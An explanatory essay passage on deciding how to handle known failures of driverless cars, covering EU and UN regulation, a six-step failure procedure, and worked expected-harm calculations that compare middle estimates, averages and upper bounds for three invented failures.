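The EU also restricts exposure. Since 2022, it has allowed up to 1,500 registrations a year of each type of driverless vehicle. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026) begins to lift this limit, but only for cars that park themselves. These cars may drive at no more than 30 km/h and must avoid all collisions with people or obstacles in their path, with no exception for rare cases. This rule is realistic in a car park because a slow car can stop within a few metres, but it would be impossible to meet on an open road.

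### The UN's careful driver

In June 2026, a United Nations forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems (UN News, *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles*, 2026). The regulations were not yet binding in October 2026. The countries concerned have six months from 30 July to object to the main regulation, which will take effect unless more than a fifth of them object (United Nations notice, 2026).

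The UN rules rely on a safety case instead of a fixed set of tests. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) explains that the manufacturer must show that its system is at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This standard can be stricter than a comparison with all human drivers, because some of them are drunk or looking at their phones. If careful drivers hit the person on the unlit road in 15% of encounters, a car that does so in 20% fails the standard, even though it is safer than the average driver.

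The residual risk must also be below the level of "unreasonable risk". Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) notes that under the draft global regulation, authorities would assess whether a manufacturer's simulations are credible and could demand more tests. An estimate that a failure is rare should not pass this assessment if it comes from a poor simulator.

The official guidance on applying these terms was still a draft in September 2026. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) records a proposal by SAE, an engineering society, to count a performance problem as an unreasonable risk only if an analysis of its frequency and severity shows that it is one. Under another proposal listed by GlobalAutoRegs, manufacturers would explain how they define a competent and careful driver, and no method would be presumed better than the others. Two manufacturers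 could then reach different conclusions about the same failure and both be following the rules.

### A procedure for a single failure

These rules say more about what a manufacturer must show than about what an engineer should do with a failed test. A reasonable procedure has six steps:

1. Check that the failure is valid. If the simulator or the oracle caused it, correct the test and look for passing runs that the same mistake may have affected.
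2. Generalise the failure and test the description on new members of the class, as well as on similar inputs outside it.
3. Estimate how often the system will meet the class and how often it will then fail. Give a range for each estimate.
4. Rate the severity by what could plausibly happen, even if nobody was hurt in the first incident.
5. Ask what could make the class more common, such as an opponent, a software update or a new place of use.
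6. Repair the fault, restrict where the system operates, add a monitor or human help, or accept the failure and record why.

If a failure could be fatal, the team shouldn't wait for the exposure estimate before acting. It can keep the cars off unlit roads from the first day and lift the restriction later if the class of failure turns out to be harmless.

The fifth step is easy to forget because people may treat the exposure measured last year as permanent. Rahmani and colleagues cite a definition of edge cases that includes new situations as well as rare ones, with electric scooters as an example. A car that handled scooters badly would have encountered almost none before rental companies arrived in its city, and many a few months later.

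Restricting what a system does is often quicker than fixing it. An automated car can slow down after dark or stay off certain roads, and a company can take away an AI agent's permission to delete files. But the restriction has to cover the whole failure class. If the team underestimates the light level at which the car starts braking late, a ban on driving in less than 20 lux could still leave it braking late at 25 lux.

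Human help suits slow failures much better than fast ones. Koopman points out that a remote assistant may need tens of seconds or longer to understand a situation, and may lack the authority or controls to resolve it. Such help comes too late for a car that has to brake within half a second. Assistants also make mistakes that the car can't correct. For example, a car that can't tell whether a traffic light is green can't detect a wrong answer from the assistant.

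The record of an accepted failure should include a description of the class, the estimated range of exposure, the severity, the reasons for the decision and the events that would reopen it. For example, it could read "We expect two to seven encounters a year; review this if there are more than seven or if we expand to another city." The next engineer can compare that estimate with the logs, which isn't possible if the record only reads "Rare, won't fix."

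### Three failures and three rankings

Three invented failures show how the choice of estimate affects the result. The fleet drives a million kilometres a day and gives 50 million rides a year. To compare the failures, the company values preventing a death at $10 million.

The first failure, which is frequent and harmless, is that the car announces the wrong street name at the end of about 1,400 rides a day, or 500,000 a year. Each mistake wastes a little of a passenger's time, which the company values at $1, so this class of failure costs about $0.5 million a year. The logs record every announcement, so this figure is accurate to within about 10%.

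The second is rare and often fatal. The fleet meets a person lying on an unlit road once in 100 million kilometres, or 3.65 times a year. The car hits the person in 20% of these encounters, and 40% of those collisions are fatal. The expected number of deaths a year is

3.65 × 0.2 × 0.4 ≈ 0.3

The team thinks this estimate could be wrong by a factor of two in either direction, which gives a range of 0.15 to 0.6 deaths a year.

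The third failure involves a new vehicle with sliding doors that the company is about to introduce. In a test, the door closed on the thin strap of a bag, the sensor missed it and the car drove off. A passenger wearing the bag would have been dragged. Nobody knows how often this will happen, because the new vehicle has never carried the public and the existing logs don't show trapped straps. The team's estimates range from one such incident in 500 million rides to one in 500,000. If 1% of the incidents are fatal, that means between 0.001 and 1 death a year.

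A single "best estimate" for the third failure could mean two quite different things. The middle of the range, in the sense that the true value is equally likely to be above or below it, is about 0.03 deaths a year if each power of ten in the range is equally likely. The average is higher. For a range from *a* to *b*, it is

average = (*b* − *a*) / ln(*b* / *a*)

which here gives 0.999 / 6.9, or about 0.145 deaths a year. About 90% of this average comes from the possibility that the true value is between 0.1 and 1, although the chance of that is only one in three. The same formula for the second failure gives 0.32, hardly more than its middle estimate of 0.3.

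The table gives the cost of each failure in millions of dollars a year:

| Failure | Middle estimate | Average | Top of the range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong street name | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.55 |
| Person lying on an unlit road | 3.0 | 3.2 | 6 |
| Strap caught in the door | 0.3 | 1.4 | 10 |

The strap ranks last by its middle estimate, second by its average and first by the top of its range. Expected harm is the average, so a team that uses the middle estimate instead will underrate the failures it understands least.

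Ranking by the top of the range is more cautious, but it favors classes that nobody has studied, because their ranges are usually wide. Anyone who can imagine a worse case can also move a class up the list. And the classes can't all be as bad as their upper limits. Suppose a team has 100 poorly understood failures in its existing cars and gives each an upper limit of one death a year, for a total of 100. If the fleet has driven for a year without a death, the rule of three limits all of them *together* to about three deaths a year.

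The top of the range is therefore more useful for deciding what to investigate first than what to repair first. The strap should be investigated first because better data could change the decision about it, while more data on the street names would not change the decision about them.

The company could also protect passengers while it collects the data by making the new cars creep forward for the first metre and stop if something pulls on the door. This would add one second to each ride, or about 14,000 hours a year, which costs about $280,000 if an hour of a passenger's time is worth $20. If the slow start prevents 90% of the harm, it is worth about $1.3 million a year by the average but only $285,000 by the middle estimate, barely more than it costs. The slow start would also let the company count trapped straps before they hurt anyone. If five million rides, about five weeks of operation,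 pass without a trapped strap, the upper limit falls from 100 incidents a year to about 30, provided that the pull detector detects thin straps.

### When is a repair worth its cost?

The order in which the team does the work should depend on more than the ranking by harm. Correcting the street names might cost $50,000 and would pay for itself in about five weeks, so the team could reasonably do it first, especially if the people who maintain the maps can't help with the other two failures.

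The failure involving the person on the unlit road is more expensive to fix. Suppose that retraining the car's detection network costs $4 million and prevents 80% of these deaths for three years. At the average of $3.2 million a year, the benefit is about $7.8 million.

If there is a 10% chance that retraining introduces a new fault that kills one person before anyone finds it, the expected cost is $1 million. The repair is still worth making, with a net benefit of about $2.8 million, but it would not be if the chance of such a fault were above about 38%. The team can lower this chance by testing the retrained network thoroughly, and should include the cost of those tests in the comparison.

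Slowing down on unlit roads might prevent most of the deaths that repairing the fault would, without changing the network. The team could easily miss this option if it considers only whether to repair the fault or leave it.

These calculations also assume that enough minor failures can be as bad as a death. Valuing a death at $10 million and a wrong street name at $1 implies that ten million wrong street names are as bad as one death. Many people would reject that comparison whatever the numbers. A team that agrees with them can rank fatal failures only against each other and handle minor ones with a separate budget.

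### Must a known severe failure always be treated?

SAE's proposal for the UN guidance reflects the view that whether a problem is an unreasonable risk should depend on both its frequency and its severity. Koopman puts much more weight on severity. He argues that a rare event that could cause severe harm "must still be handled", and that companies should fix an edge case when they first see it instead of waiting for an embarrassing news story.

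The best argument for Koopman's position is that the estimated failure rate is usually the least reliable number in the calculation. It depends on the tail of the operational profile, and the company that estimates it often saves money if the estimate is low. A rule that severe failures always need a response doesn't depend on that estimate. It also prevents a company from accepting hundreds of severe failures one at a time because each is rare. Accepting them all would be dangerous if automated driving has the heavy tail that Koopman describes.

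But a company can't repair everything. Koopman himself says the real question is whether companies can catch enough edge cases for people to accept the remaining risk. Every repair takes engineers away from other work, and Adams's data show that some repairs prevent almost nothing. If a team spends a year on a failure that would kill someone once in 10,000 years, it may leave a much more dangerous one unrepaired.

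The two positions are closer than they look, because a team can handle a failure without repairing it. Koopman asks for both an operational response and an engineering response, and a speed limit or a slow start can be enough for the operational one. A sensible rule is to investigate every known failure that could kill someone and take any cheap precaution against it. The team can then use expected harm to decide whether to make an expensive repair as well. This costs more than ignoring every failure with a low estimated rate, but it limits the damage when the estimate is wrong.

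Teams also need to add up the expected deaths from all the failures they accept. The EU's suggested criterion would allow the invented fleet about 1.5 deaths a year. The failure involving the person on the unlit road accounts for 0.3 of those, so five similar failures would use up the whole allowance and leave no room for undiscovered faults. A team that judged each failure separately might accept all five and then exceed the limit with a sixth, because none looks serious on its own.
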